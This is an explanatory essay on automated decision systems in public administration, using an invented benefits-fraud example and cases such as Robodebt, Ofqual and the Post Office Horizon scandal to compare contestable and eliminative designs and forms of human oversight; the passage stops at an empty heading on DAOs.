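# Contestable and eliminative designs of automated decision systems, and the role of human oversight

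## What automated decision systems are and where people can intervene

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about people, or produces a score or recommendation used to make one. Banks use these systems to grant or refuse loans, employers to screen job applications, exam boards to set grades, welfare agencies to check claims, and armed forces to select targets. The person affected by the decision is called the decision subject. Some systems let that person challenge the result and get it changed, while in others nobody inside or outside the organisation can change it. Lawyers, designers, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about what causes this difference and how much a human overseer can do to correct it.

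The software need not involve artificial intelligence. Canada's federal directive on automated decisions covers everything from fixed rules to advanced AI, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only show an officer a score or a summary during the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces data protection rules within the EU's own institutions, uses a slightly narrower definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It also includes software with hand-written rules, but not every recommendation tool. Where staff rely heavily on a tool's recommendations, however, the EDPS wants organisations to treat the tool as if it decided alone.

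### From a goal to a decision

An invented example illustrates the steps. A benefits agency pays a monthly income supplement to 100,000 people and wants software to find fraud among them.

The agency first has to choose a goal, and then something measurable to stand in for it. To find cheating, it predicts whether investigators would rule a claim fraudulent, because it has records of their past rulings but not of who actually cheated. Such stand-ins can go badly wrong. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes an algorithm for picking patients who would benefit from extra care. Its developers used the cost of care as the stand-in for need. Care for Black patients cost less than care for equally ill patients of other groups, because of disparities in who sought and received it, so the algorithm underestimated how much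 Black patients would benefit.

The next step is to choose the data, such as wage records from the tax office, addresses and earlier claims. The choice of fields determines which facts can count later. The same textbook chapter describes an assessment for state-provided home care that included a field for foot problems. The assessor accurately recorded that an amputee had none.

The agency then writes rules or trains a model. It could translate its existing fraud policy into code, with programmers deciding whatever the policy left vague. It could also train a model to imitate its caseworkers' past decisions, or to find the patterns in the data that best predict the target. Suppose it chooses the last option, and the model gives every claim a score between 0 and 1.

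A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold for acting on it. Say 2,000 of the 100,000 claimants are cheating. With the threshold at 0.6, the model flags 1,400 of them, along with 5% of the 98,000 honest claimants, or 4,900 people, so 78% of the people flagged are honest. With the threshold at 0.8, it flags 800 of the cheats and 1% of the honest claimants, or 980 people, so 55% of the people flagged are still honest. With a higher threshold, the model flags fewer honest people but misses more fraud, and the agency can't calculate where to set it without first deciding how bad each kind of mistake is.

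The remaining stages are making the decision, carrying it out and reviewing it. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, arguing that each raises its own question of responsibility. In the benefit example, a score of 0.83 is a prediction, "look at this claim" is a recommendation, "this person is not entitled" is a decision, and stopping the payments is its execution. The agency can keep these stages separate or combine them all into one step.

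### Two versions of one system

The agency could build the last steps in two ways, using the same model, data and threshold. In the first version, a flag opens a file while payment continues. A caseworker writes to the claimant, hears the explanation and passes the file to an official, who can overrule the flag. In the second version, a flag stops the payment the same night. The clerk at the counter can see the stop on a screen, but nobody has the authority to lift it.

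For example, a cleaner's employer changed payroll company in March, so the tax office has her wages recorded twice. Her income appears to have doubled without her telling the agency, so her claim scores 0.83. In the first version, she can resolve this by showing two payslips, but in the second, nobody can act on them.

The first version is a contestable design. People can challenge a decision or the rule behind it, someone must answer the challenge, and the outcome can change. The second is an eliminative design, which leaves no point where human judgement can stop, change or reverse the outcome. Judgement here means deciding a particular case by weighing reasons that no rule fully fixes in advance, as the official does with the payslips.

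"Contestable" is an established term in this field. Yurrita and colleagues (2025) describe a growing number of researchers in human-computer interaction who want high-risk public systems to be contestable, and *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a design study, cites a definition of such systems as "open and responsive to human intervention" throughout their life. "Eliminative" is a label, rather than an established term, for a contrast that authors draw under several names. For instance, *Erasing Agonism* (2026) compares government by algorithm with Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful sovereign, and argues that government by algorithm goes further in its "suppression of contestation".

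Most real systems lie somewhere between the contestable and eliminative designs, and the formal powers of staff are a poor guide to where. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the authority to override the result, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the EDPS dates to 2016–2019, compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax records, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were supposed to validate the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. Both systems were near the contestable end of the range on paper, but the people subject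 to them would have placed them much closer to the eliminative end.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions describes something closer to the first version. In a written answer of 22 October 2026, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), it said that it uses no AI or machine-learning model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to pick claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. The two statements are compatible because a review checks whether a claim is accurate and is not itself a fraud investigation, though it can presumably lead to one. Neither statement covers how much time staff have for each case or what happens to a claimant who disagrees with their decision.

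### In, on and over the loop

Engineers and regulators usually describe people's role in these systems in terms of a loop. A person in the loop approves each case. A person on the loop watches the system run and steps in when something looks wrong. A person over the loop sets the goals and reviews the aggregate results.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the image with a test of whether the decision would be made if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If it would, but the person could have prevented or changed it, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. At the agency, an official is a gate if no payment stops until they sign, and a switch if payment stops after five days unless they object. The official's desk, screen and training may be the same in both cases. But if the official is ill and does not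 act, the cleaner is still paid under the first arrangement and not under the second.

The terms for the highest level of oversight are less settled. Baum and Laux have no separate "over the loop" category and treat periodic review and setting limits in advance as two further ways of being on the loop, while *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) calls the person with ultimate authority the "human in command". The timing of an intervention matters more than its name. Baum and Laux point out that a person who intervenes before an output takes effect can change that output, but one who reviews last month's figures or sets limits beforehand can only influence the overall pattern of decisions. In the second version of the benefit system, a director could therefore study the totals every month and reduce the number of false flags every year, and the cleaner would still have no way to get her March payment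 back.

Darapaneni and colleagues expect people in the loop to rubber-stamp decisions when the volume is high, people on the loop to lose vigilance, and people over the loop to notice individual harm late. In one of their examples, a loan-servicing program drafts about 300 proposals a day for human review. One reviewer handling them all in an eight-hour day would have about 96 seconds for each.

Human oversight covers any arrangement in which people monitor, approve, correct or stop an automated system, but having a place in the diagram is not enough to provide it. Baum and Laux use the term more strictly, for someone who is prepared and positioned to monitor the system and to intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. An official who must click "approve" on every file, and does so without thinking, is in the loop but does not oversee the system. The EDPS, drawing on work by Sterz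 and colleagues, lists four conditions for effective oversight: a means of intervening, the information needed to evaluate the decision, the power to override it, and intentions that fit the role. The counter clerk in the second version may well have the information and the good intentions, but lacks a means of intervening and the power to use it. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) calls this power the authority to change the output. Experiments can measure how often reviewers who have that authority catch the system's mistakes.

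All of these people work for the agency or on its behalf. The cleaner is not in, on or over the loop. *Contestable Camera Cars* reports one view that, for this reason, a human in the loop is not enough for contestability unless decision subjects and the people in control can also argue with each other.

### What a challenge can reach

People can challenge a single decision, the rule that produced it, or the use of the system at all. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from a hospital, in which a radiologist overrides one output of a diagnostic tool, a governance committee restricts the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends its use.

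Fixing a problem at one level does not fix it at the next. If the cleaner gets her payment back, everyone else on the new payroll system may still be flagged next month, because the rule still counts a duplicate record as undeclared income. If the agency then corrects the rule, a claimants' association can still object to scoring people for fraud because they are poor enough to need a supplement. Similarly, a better stand-in for need would fix the healthcare algorithm's rule, but *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that the healthcare system's real goal may have been to cut costs. In that case the objection is to the goal, and a better stand-in would not answer it.

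Being able to intervene at one level also does not guarantee being able to intervene at another. When Ofqual, the exams regulator, standardised grades by algorithm in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group existed, but according to the EDPS it could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. People could object to the rule, but no one was required to act on their objections. Who can bring a challenge also varies. In the hospital example, all three interventions come from staff. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) distinguishes tools that let expert users question and correct a model from arrangements that let decision subjects appeal, and notes that an appeal may not require the subject to use the software.

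Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish three things people may want when they ask for an explanation: justification, recourse and contestation. Justification concerns whether the use of the model is defensible for the whole population it will affect. This is mostly for experts to establish, by showing that the model is reliable and its use is fair. Recourse is information about what a person could change about themselves to get a different decision in future. Contestation means challenging a decision already made about one person as wrong. Many authors also use "contestation" for challenges to the system that made the decision, but Huang and Grote put questions about the system as a whole under justification.

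The cleaner's case shows why recourse is no substitute for contestation. The agency might tell her, truthfully, that a recorded income £900 lower would have kept her below the threshold. This doesn't help her, because her real income is already £900 lower, and taken at face value it is advice to work less. She needs to know that the record holds two sets of wages from one employer. Recourse assumes that the decision was sound and that both sides are cooperating, whereas someone who contests a decision suspects an error, which the organisation may have reasons to hide.

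Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and adopt the lower standard. The cleaner could meet it with a payslip that does not match the record, while a correction from the tax office would probably meet the higher standard. They define contestability narrowly, as giving a person information on which to base a demand to revoke a decision, and they acknowledge that the demand also depends on conditions such as legal safeguards. The wider definition is more useful for comparing whole designs, because the cleaner in the second version has all the information she could want.

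Adding an override button and a complaints desk to the second version may not be enough, because openness to challenge may not be a property of the design. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) accepts that better design could deal with many faults of government algorithms, but raises the concern that too much efficiency may be incompatible with liberal democracies, which depend on the friction of officials arguing with one another and talking back. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) also focuses on the nature of algorithmic decisions, which it contrasts with the plurality, the capacity for new beginnings and the judgement that the political philosopher Hannah Arendt valued in people deciding together. If the problem lies in the nature of algorithmic decisions, the first version has it too, in a milder form. Other authors doubt that an official's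 freedom to decide deserves this much protection.

In New Zealand, a law in force since March 2026 requires the welfare ministry to check certain payments at least once every 52 weeks, partly by automated means. News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut but the ministry says some were* (2026) reports that in August the ministry confirmed it had wrongly suspended some people's payments. The ministry said this happened because staff could not keep up with the paperwork. A claimant in that position loses the money much as the cleaner does, although the fault lies in staffing and procedure. The positions disagree about whether openness to challenge depends mainly on how people design a system, on automation itself, or on the institutions around it.

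## The view that systems can be designed to stay open to challenge

Supporters of contestable design think that agencies end up with something like the second version of the benefit system because of how people chose to build it, and that different choices would have produced the first. They assume that models will keep making mistakes, but think designers can still decide who finds out about a mistake, who has to answer for it, and how much of the system can change afterwards.

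One early version of this view was mainly about professionals. In 2017 Tad Hirsch and colleagues, who were working on mental health software, described contestability as "humans challenging machine predictions". According to *Contestable Camera Cars*, they argued that some predictions will always be wrong, so the people in charge of a model need to be able to step in before anyone acts on its output. In 2019 Marco Almada extended the idea, calling for "contestability by design" so that people could also intervene while developers are choosing the data and the model. Almada also saw a problem with relying on a reviewer at the end of the process, since a reviewer who sees only what the system provides has little basis for disagreeing with it.

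Claudio Sarra went further in 2020, claiming that contesting a decision means arguing about its substance, which takes a "dialectical exchange" between the decision subject and the person in control. Without that exchange, an official in the cleaner's case could conscientiously reopen her file, find two sets of wages in the tax record and confirm the stop. She has proof in her kitchen drawer that they are the same wages, but the official will get it only by asking her.

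Designers therefore have to give expert users the tools to correct a model (designing for contestability) and give decision subjects a way to appeal, such as a phone line or a counter (designing for contestation). An agency can do one well and neglect the other. Its officials might have a screen with confidence levels and an override button while claimants have no number to call, or claimants might reach a sympathetic official who can't change the record. The cleaner needs both a way to bring in her payslips and an official who can remove the duplicate.

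### Five features of a contestable system

Design researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried to fit both jobs into one framework, drawn from a review of the literature. It has five features for the system and six practices for the people who build and run it. "System" here covers the organisation as well as the software, so an understaffed appeals office counts as a design fault. *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) later adapted the framework for working designers.

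Built-in safeguards limit what the software can do on its own. The benefit agency could prevent a score from stopping a payment, or have the software hold back any flag based on two identical wage entries from one employer. Unlike appeals, safeguards also protect claimants who never complain.

Interactive controls, mainly for staff, let people alter a particular result. The official could mark one of the cleaner's wage records as a duplicate and run the score again. If the agency does not want to allow overrides, it can let people add context to the data instead. The cleaner could then attach a note about the change of payroll company before the model scored her claim.

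In this framework, the claimant has to learn that there was a decision, that she can challenge it, and how. The agency has to keep the inputs, the rules and the version of the model so that someone can reproduce the result months later. The claimant also needs a justification. *Contestable Camera Cars* uses Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer's distinction between explanations, which describe how a system works, and justifications, which use an outside standard to show that the result was right. "Your recorded income was £1,800" is an explanation. "The law ends the supplement at £1,500, counting all wages paid in the month" is the start of a justification. It gives the cleaner grounds to challenge the result, because the law counts wages paid and nobody paid her £1,800.

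A request for human review starts the exchange that Sarra wanted. The reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and access to evidence that the model did not have. A successful challenge should bring a new decision, a reversal or compensation, so the cleaner could expect to receive her missed payment and perhaps the late-rent fee her landlord charged. Someone else can make the request for her, and claimants with the same problem should be able to act together.

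Tools for scrutiny let outsiders examine the whole system. They include documentation of the data and the model, performance figures, and a comparison with how well officials did the same job unaided. A claimants' association could use them to discover that flags had jumped in March among people paid through one payroll company, which no claimant could see from her own letter.

### Six practices for building and running it

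Ex-ante safeguards are put in place before any software exists. The agency assesses the likely harms and decides who can contest what, and who must answer. If it also made contestability a condition of accepting the finished product, it could reject the second version.

Agonistic development, from the Greek word for a contest, includes the people affected by a system in arguments about its data and modelling. Claimants might object, for example, that investigators' past rulings are a poor measure of fraud because investigators looked hardest at certain neighbourhoods. These arguments are meant to continue for as long as the system does, with every settlement open to revision. The concern is that a one-off consultation would be only for show.

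Quality assurance during development would include testing the system on people with unusual records, such as two payroll companies in one month, and studying what officials need before they are willing and able to intervene. After deployment, it means monitoring errors and looking for patterns in appeals. If 60 people win appeals in April and 45 of them have the same payroll company, the agency should correct the rule and restore payments to everyone affected, including people who never appealed. A conventional complaints office that closes each file separately could easily miss the pattern.

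Risk mitigation mostly means teaching staff and claimants how the system works and where it is weak. Third-party oversight gives regulators, auditors and campaign groups a continuing role. If the agency or its supplier has a good reason to keep the model secret, a trusted outside body can inspect it instead.

The framework is thorough, but little evidence supports it. *Contestable Camera Cars* acknowledges that most of the works the framework draws on are theoretical and that nobody had validated it. The framework's designers had public services in mind and thought it probably did not cover lethal autonomous weapons, where the stakes are extreme, or vehicles that share control with a driver, where there is no time to exchange arguments.

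### An arena for disagreement

Someone who only wanted fewer errors could support most of these measures, but the framework also rests on a political theory, Chantal Mouffe's agonistic pluralism. As Alfrink and colleagues describe it, conflict between people with different values is a permanent and productive part of democratic life, and the search for consensus tends to erase differences. Mouffe wants politics to turn enemies into adversaries, who accept each other as legitimate while still trying to prevail. Adversaries need an "arena" for this conflict, and Alfrink and colleagues propose that public AI systems should be one.

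Mouffe's theory fits the claimants' association's objection much better than the dispute over the cleaner's wages. The wage dispute has a correct answer, which the agency can establish from the payslips. The association's members think it is wrong to score people for fraud because they are poor, while a minister might think taxpayers are entitled to the check, and payslips can't settle that disagreement. A design based on Mouffe therefore has to let people challenge the policy, which an appeals desk can't offer.

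*Contestable Camera Cars* describes five routes, which it calls loops, for challenging a city's automated systems. Residents can appeal against a decision, take part in developing the software, or take part in making the policy. In the other two loops, the city looks for patterns across many appeals and uses them to correct either the software or the policy. These loops operate alongside the ordinary route of electing a council. The study suggests that a public system needs all five to be fully contestable.

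Alfrink and colleagues turned these ideas into a comic-style infographic and tried it out in five workshops with 18 professional designers in the Netherlands. After a short introduction to the arena idea, the designers spent 33 to 55 minutes redesigning a system that Amsterdam had planned for screening reports of illegal holiday lets. In the city's plan, a model would estimate the probability of fraud and a civil servant would decide whether to investigate. The ten resulting designs included an "open desk" where residents could hear an explanation and perhaps correct their data, penalties that took account of honest mistakes, and a notice to residents as soon as someone reported them.

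The study does not set out to measure whether the designers liked the loops, but some of their remarks bear on the question. One thought that openness could help the government and the public improve the system together. Another imagined a resident who wanted a week's holiday and then spent a year proving which of two flats was hers. One group concluded that it was better to avoid wrongful fines than to give people a way to correct them, because corrections take so much effort even when human help is easy to get.

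Alfrink and colleagues sorted the designs' features into nine mechanisms and judged that four expressed the arena idea. They take this as a sign that the metaphor works, which seems generous because the designers had just heard it explained, there was no comparison group, and the researchers who did the sorting describe themselves as advocates of contestability. The other five mechanisms are more informative. In three, the designers treated the system as a black box that only needed opening up, and in two they treated it as a benevolent sovereign. One of those two would have given every citizen an annual risk assessment, even though the designers had been asked for a more contestable system.

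Seven of the ten designs included a way to request human intervention, but only two mentioned monitoring appeals for patterns and only two mentioned public participation in policymaking, in each case briefly. Even with all the loops in front of them, the designers mostly concentrated on individual cases and made the least use of the parts that owe most to Mouffe.

### Other places to put the argument

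*Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) focuses on the decisions that developers make. It borrows the notion of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, the options are so different in kind that neither is better, even though the choice matters a great deal. The benefit agency faces something like this when it sets the threshold. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 spares 3,920 honest claimants a flag but lets 600 more cheats through.

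Dobbe and colleagues distinguish cases where a standard exists but the system has yet to learn it from cases where no one has agreed on a standard. In the second kind, a developer can't learn the right trade-off from data on what people prefer, because there is no standard to learn. They want developers to open channels through which the people affected can help set the criteria, and they regard deliberation as a goal of safety work as well as a method. On this view, a claimant who objects to 0.6 is helping to create the standard. Channels alone do not determine who prevails if the claimants want 0.8 and the finance ministry wants 0.6, and Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge that stakeholders differ in political power.

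Niva Elkin-Koren proposed in 2020 that algorithms should contest one another. She was writing about content filtering, but the idea also applies to other decisions. A second system, controlled from outside the organisation, would check its decisions. If the two systems reached different results, the case would go to a human reviewer or an automated dispute procedure. The second system could also keep a record for outside scrutiny. In the benefit example, an ombudsman's model might detect that the cleaner's wages had been counted twice and send her file to an official before she lost any money. This works only if the two systems make different mistakes. If both used the same tax records and added them up the same way, both would count her wages twice and her case would not be sent for review.

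Public agencies could also let the people affected build part of the model. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, point agencies to WeBuildAI, a framework in which stakeholders express their views as computational models that help shape the algorithm's policy. Claimants could use it to state how they would weigh a missed fraud against a wrongly stopped payment. They would need time and interest to take part, and Yurrita and colleagues suggest that public bodies could fund participating groups while leaving them independent.

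### Cost, volume and gaming

Hearings take staff time. Suppose an official needs two hours to hear each person the benefit system flags. At a threshold of 0.8, the system flags 1,780 people, and hearing them takes 3,560 hours, a year's work for about two full-time officials. At 0.6, it flags 6,300 people, and the agency needs more than seven officials. An agency that automates because it is short of staff may be the least able to hold the hearings, especially if it sets a low threshold.

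*Contestable Camera Cars* showed 17 Amsterdam civil servants a video of an imaginary system in which residents could challenge the city's use of camera cars to find rubbish. They were broadly sympathetic, but several worried about resources. One compared the likely workload to that of freedom of information requests, which staff were two years behind on. The city would also have to predict how many people would complain before it could hire anyone to respond, and meeting each of them in person would often take too much labour.

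Yurrita and colleagues reply that agencies should first make sure their ordinary oversight works, so that fewer errors reach the public. Agencies could then extend reviewers' capacity with chatbots or methods for detecting insincere challenges, provided people still feel heard. If that fails, Yurrita and colleagues accept that an agency may have to stop using the system. This answer is demanding because it requires any agency that automates decisions to commit the resources needed to hear objections.

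A large number of requests may also be unrepresentative. Affluent neighbourhoods in Amsterdam report more stray rubbish than disadvantaged ones, so they get better service. Some civil servants feared that contestability would give resourceful residents even more influence, and many thought that staff should weigh complaints rather than change the system after each one. Letting organisations complain on people's behalf would help, as would collective challenges, which interviewees in the study by Yurrita and colleagues considered a more realistic way to contest the algorithm itself. One interviewee said they would not start by trying to discredit the AI if nobody else in their circle had received a letter.

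Openness can also help people cheat. If the agency announced that identical wage entries prevent a flag, a dishonest employer could submit such entries. The usual reply is to let an independent inspector see the model, while claimants see only the facts and rules in their own cases. That would be enough for the cleaner, but the claimants' association would have to trust the inspector's account of much of what it wanted to know.

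### When a complaints channel protects a bad system

A complaints channel can make a bad system look acceptable. The Delft framework's designers concede that developers could use adversarial procedures to cover for their negligence, and would require developers to account for the decisions that led to each dispute. Some of the Amsterdam civil servants similarly argued that government should take responsibility rather than use participation to avoid it.

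Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had experience of letting out their homes. Each read a mock letter accusing them of doing so illegally. They valued the right to object, but agreed that correcting the machine's mistakes was not their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. One wanted employees to contest the AI's result "before they send you the letter". All 21 interviewees had at least a bachelor's degree, so the burden of objecting would probably be heavier for many people who deal with a benefits agency.

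A duty to account for past decisions answers only part of this objection. An agency could document every choice, hear every appeal and correct every duplicate record while running a scheme that ought not to exist. The people affected also need a way to get the scheme withdrawn, which requires working feedback loops to policy. Supporters of contestable design include these loops in their diagrams, but there is much less evidence of them in practice.

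### How much has been tried

*Contestable Camera Cars* describes Amsterdam's parking enforcement, which already has several features of a contestable system. Camera cars read number plates and check them against a register of permits and payments. If a driver has not paid within five minutes of the scan, an inspector checks four photographs for an innocent reason, such as unloading or waiting at a traffic light, and in doubtful cases sends a colleague on a scooter. The owner has six weeks to appeal on a website that shows the photographs, and a separate service will object on the owner's behalf for free. Owners and the city can therefore exchange evidence, although their disputes are unusually simple, since a photograph can settle whether someone was unloading a van but not whether a claimant is cheating.

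The civil servants interviewed in 2022 gave a less encouraging account of the city's wider arrangements. The human checks in enforcement existed more to comply with the law than to control quality. Staff could report faults through a system linked to software development, but residents could not report them directly, and the city could not yet use residents' corrections to retrain its models. Residents mostly took part in individual projects and had no influence on the policy decisions behind them. Even a successful pilot could easily take three to five years to reach daily use.

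The holiday-let system, which Alfrink and colleagues and Yurrita and colleagues both used as their example, is further behind. The pandemic disrupted its pilot, and new permit rules then made other forms of enforcement more practical. The system had still not gone into use by January 2024, so both studies explored how people might challenge it before anyone had needed to.

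## The view that some designs shut out human judgement by construction

Supporters of contestable design treat an appeals desk or an override button as something an organisation can add if it is willing to fund it. Several legal theorists doubt that this is always possible. They argue that some software cannot accommodate such additions, and so excludes human judgement whatever the people running it would prefer. Poland's employment advisers and Australia's Robodebt staff had powers that their workloads, managers and targets discouraged them from using, so more time or better orders might have helped. In the second version of the benefit system, the clerk could not restore the cleaner's payment even with ample time and sympathy, because the software has no function for doing so.

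On this view, how programmers understand their own work matters little. A review in Jotwell, a journal that recommends legal scholarship, praises the legal theorist Laurence Diver for looking at how code affects its users instead of whether its programmers see themselves as regulators. The agency's record-matching routine determines whether the cleaner can pay her rent, even though whoever wrote it probably did not feel like a regulator.

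### Five ways to exclude judgement

The simplest way to shut out human judgement is to have a rule take effect with no pause. Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, gives the example of a system that stops benefit payments whenever it flags someone as a probable fraudster, at a threshold its makers set in advance. Even a short pause can leave room for human judgement. Diver (2022), in *Digisprudence*, describes a speed camera whose photographs go to a person before any fine is sent, so that they can notice if a car was an ambulance. Nothing technical prevents the police from skipping this step.

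A design can also shut out human judgement by making an action impossible to undo. Diver's example is copy-protection software that Sony BMG put on music CDs. When the software turned out to be harmful, the company could not alter the discs and had to recall more than seven million of them. An agency can make a missed benefit payment later, but whether that undoes the harm depends on what has happened in the meantime. If the cleaner loses her flat in May because she wasn't paid her March money, paying her in June won't get the flat back.

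A system may also accept only a fixed list of inputs. If a programmer provides for conditions A, B and C, the program cannot respond to D, however important D is. Diver borrows a case from the legal philosopher Zenon Bańkowski, in which a library lends ebooks that delete themselves when the loan ends. A librarian might have given extra time to a student who fell ill before exams, but the program has no field for illness. The benefit system likewise has fields for wages and employers, but none for explaining why two entries describe the same wages. Hildebrandt raises the possibility that people will also be allowed to appeal only in terms the software can process.

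Sometimes there is no record of the grounds for a decision. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, point out that digital systems do not by nature produce the records that accountability needs, or store them safely. Diver describes how Horizon, the accounting system of Britain's Post Office, cut off branch operators' access to the relevant logs when it detected a shortfall. The courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the accused could no longer get that evidence. Diver puts the number of wrongful convictions at over 900.

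Finally, there may be no one with the authority to change the result, as at the cleaner's benefit office. Having someone sign the decision does not necessarily solve this. Hildebrandt asks when a decision a person makes with software should still count as automated, for instance because the person does not understand it or has no power to depart from the output.

The last obstacle, the lack of an official who can restore the money, matters most. With such an official, the cleaner may get through an instant stop, a missing field and poor records, though with some difficulty. Without one, she would still be stuck even if the agency fixed the other four obstacles. This complicates the claim that the architecture excludes human judgement, because authority comes from organisations as well as from software. A manager can give an official the authority to restore the money, but the official can't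 use it until the software allows it.

### Making a breach impossible

The legal scholar Roger Brownsword uses the term "technological management" for making a breach impossible instead of forbidding it. *In the year 2061* (Brownsword, 2015) predicted that technological management would by then be a significant means of regulation alongside law, morality and social norms.

His later article, *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (2019), uses the two-day closure of Gatwick airport in December 2018, after an unauthorised drone was sighted, as an example. The government promised new police powers and a wider no-fly zone. Both are rules about what people ought to do, and a determined drone owner can break them. Others wanted technology that would make it impossible in practice to fly a drone near an airport, which would replace rules about what people ought to do with limits on what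 they can do.

Brownsword's book *Law, Technology and Society* describes an imaginary shop where the exit doors stay shut until a customer has paid, and the entrance stays shut to people whose profiles suggest they are poor or dishonest. The entrance seems much worse, because a customer at the exit can pay and leave, while a person refused entry has been judged on a profile she may never see. She has broken no rule, so she has no accusation to answer, and she has received no letter that she could appeal against.

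Ordinary law needs people to act before it takes effect. In *The Artificial Intelligence of European Union Law* (2020), Hildebrandt notes that breaking the criminal law leads to "punishability" rather than immediate punishment. Somebody still has to prosecute and a court has to convict, which gives them a chance to consider a good excuse. Diver mentions a driver who speeds to get an injured passenger to hospital. If the car could not exceed the limit, the driver could not choose to speed, and no court would consider whether the emergency excused it.

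Some technological management is harmless. For example, few people want to be able to open a train door at full speed. Brownsword expects technological management to serve health and safety as well as crime control, and in *Technological management and the rule of law* he asks whether and how the Rule of Law could apply to it. The case against it is strongest where people could have a good reason to do what the technology prevents.

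### Rules that people can dispute

Hildebrandt starts from the fact that a written rule can mean more than one thing. Suppose the benefits statute stops the supplement for anyone who fails "without good reason" to report a rise in income. A claimant can understand this well enough to plan around it, and can also dispute what counts as a good reason. Because the wording does not settle that question, whoever applies the rule has to justify one reading over another, and an independent court has the last word. In Hildebrandt's view, legal certainty therefore depends on people being able both to foresee the consequences of their actions and to contest the interpretation of the rule.

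A program needs exact conditions, so a programmer can't leave "good reason" open to interpretation. Someone has to choose an interpretation while writing the program, which then applies it to everyone. Hildebrandt describes this as folding "enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke". The programmer can add exceptions, but only for situations somebody has foreseen, and Hildebrandt expects the list always to lag behind events.

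Open wording also gives officials room to be arbitrary, which is one of the main arguments for removing their discretion. And some rules need little interpretation. A computer can check the cleaner's income against the £1,500 limit more reliably than a tired clerk can. But somebody still had to decide what counts as income, and her case went wrong at that step.

The technology has also changed since 2020, and a language model can now process a letter about a change of payroll company. Automated systems are therefore no longer generally limited to a fixed list of inputs, as hand-written rules were. This would help the cleaner only if the letter could change the result and she could dispute the model's interpretation of it.

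Hildebrandt thinks some legal software can leave room for human judgement. COHUBICOL, her research project on law and computing, distinguishes "legal by design", which automates compliance, from "legal protection by design", which builds in ways to contest decisions. She also accepts that people can contest the output of these systems in court as long as the systems operate under the rule of law, and suggests that their rigid interpretations could cause a surge in litigation.

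### Diver's standards for code

Diver wants to prevent the problem before anyone releases the software. He argues that democracies do not let legislatures impose rules arbitrarily, so they should not let software companies do it either. He proposes standards of choice, transparency, delay, oversight and contestability.

Choice means that users can depart from the default settings where it matters to them. Transparency covers who made the software, what it is for and how it works. Delay is a pause before an action takes effect, while the user can still intervene. Oversight here means the maker's continuing ability to correct the code after release. Contestability, which ranks above the others, requires that people understand enough to object and that a court can examine the evidence.

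Diver expects the importance of each standard to vary with the purpose of the software, but thinks that code meeting none of them is unlikely to be legitimate and that illegitimate code should not be released. He would build some of the standards into the programs developers use to write code. These programs already flag faulty syntax, and could also require a comment explaining what a rule is meant to do. Deciding whether a pause is long enough would still take judgement.

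The standards suit consumer products better than public agencies. The buyer of a smart thermostat can choose its settings or return it, but the cleaner did not choose the benefit system and can't take her claim to a competitor. Choice is of little use to her. A delay of a few days before her benefit stops, with someone to hear her during it, would be worth a month's rent to her.

### Discretion moves to the system's designers

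Two decades earlier, in 2002, the public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis had described a related change. Dutch agencies dealing with student grants and traffic fines had moved from "street-level" to "system-level" bureaucracy. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet people and decide their cases, using discretion where the rules don't settle the matter. At an intermediate stage, which they called "screen-level", officials enter the facts into a computer that guides the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer handles cases from start to finish. The remaining staff design the system, manage it or answer the public's questions, and discretion moves to the people who turn the law into software.

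Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, place this account on one side of a long debate. Researchers on the other side find that computers give officials better information and so help them use their discretion. Goldsmith and Yang conclude that AI redistributes discretion instead of simply restricting or enlarging it. One of their examples is SALER, a system in the Spanish region of Valencia that issues alerts about possible irregularities in public contracts. Civil servants use the alerts as a starting point and can override them.

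SALER shows that automation can leave officials in charge, but saying that discretion has moved to designers is a weak answer in the benefit example. The designer who decided to add up all recorded wages used discretion over 100,000 people at once, but did so before the cleaner's employer changed payroll company, and has never heard of her. Neither the designer nor anyone else is exercising judgement about her particular case.

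Schmitz and Bryson accept that responsibility can disappear in such arrangements, at points they call "ethics sinks", but deny that AI makes these inevitable. They argue that ethics sinks result from decisions about the technology and the institution together, and that an organisation that allows them is negligent. This is close to the case for contestable design, and it leaves the theorists of exclusion with the more modest claim that some designs shut people out, though nobody has to choose those designs.

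### The DAO

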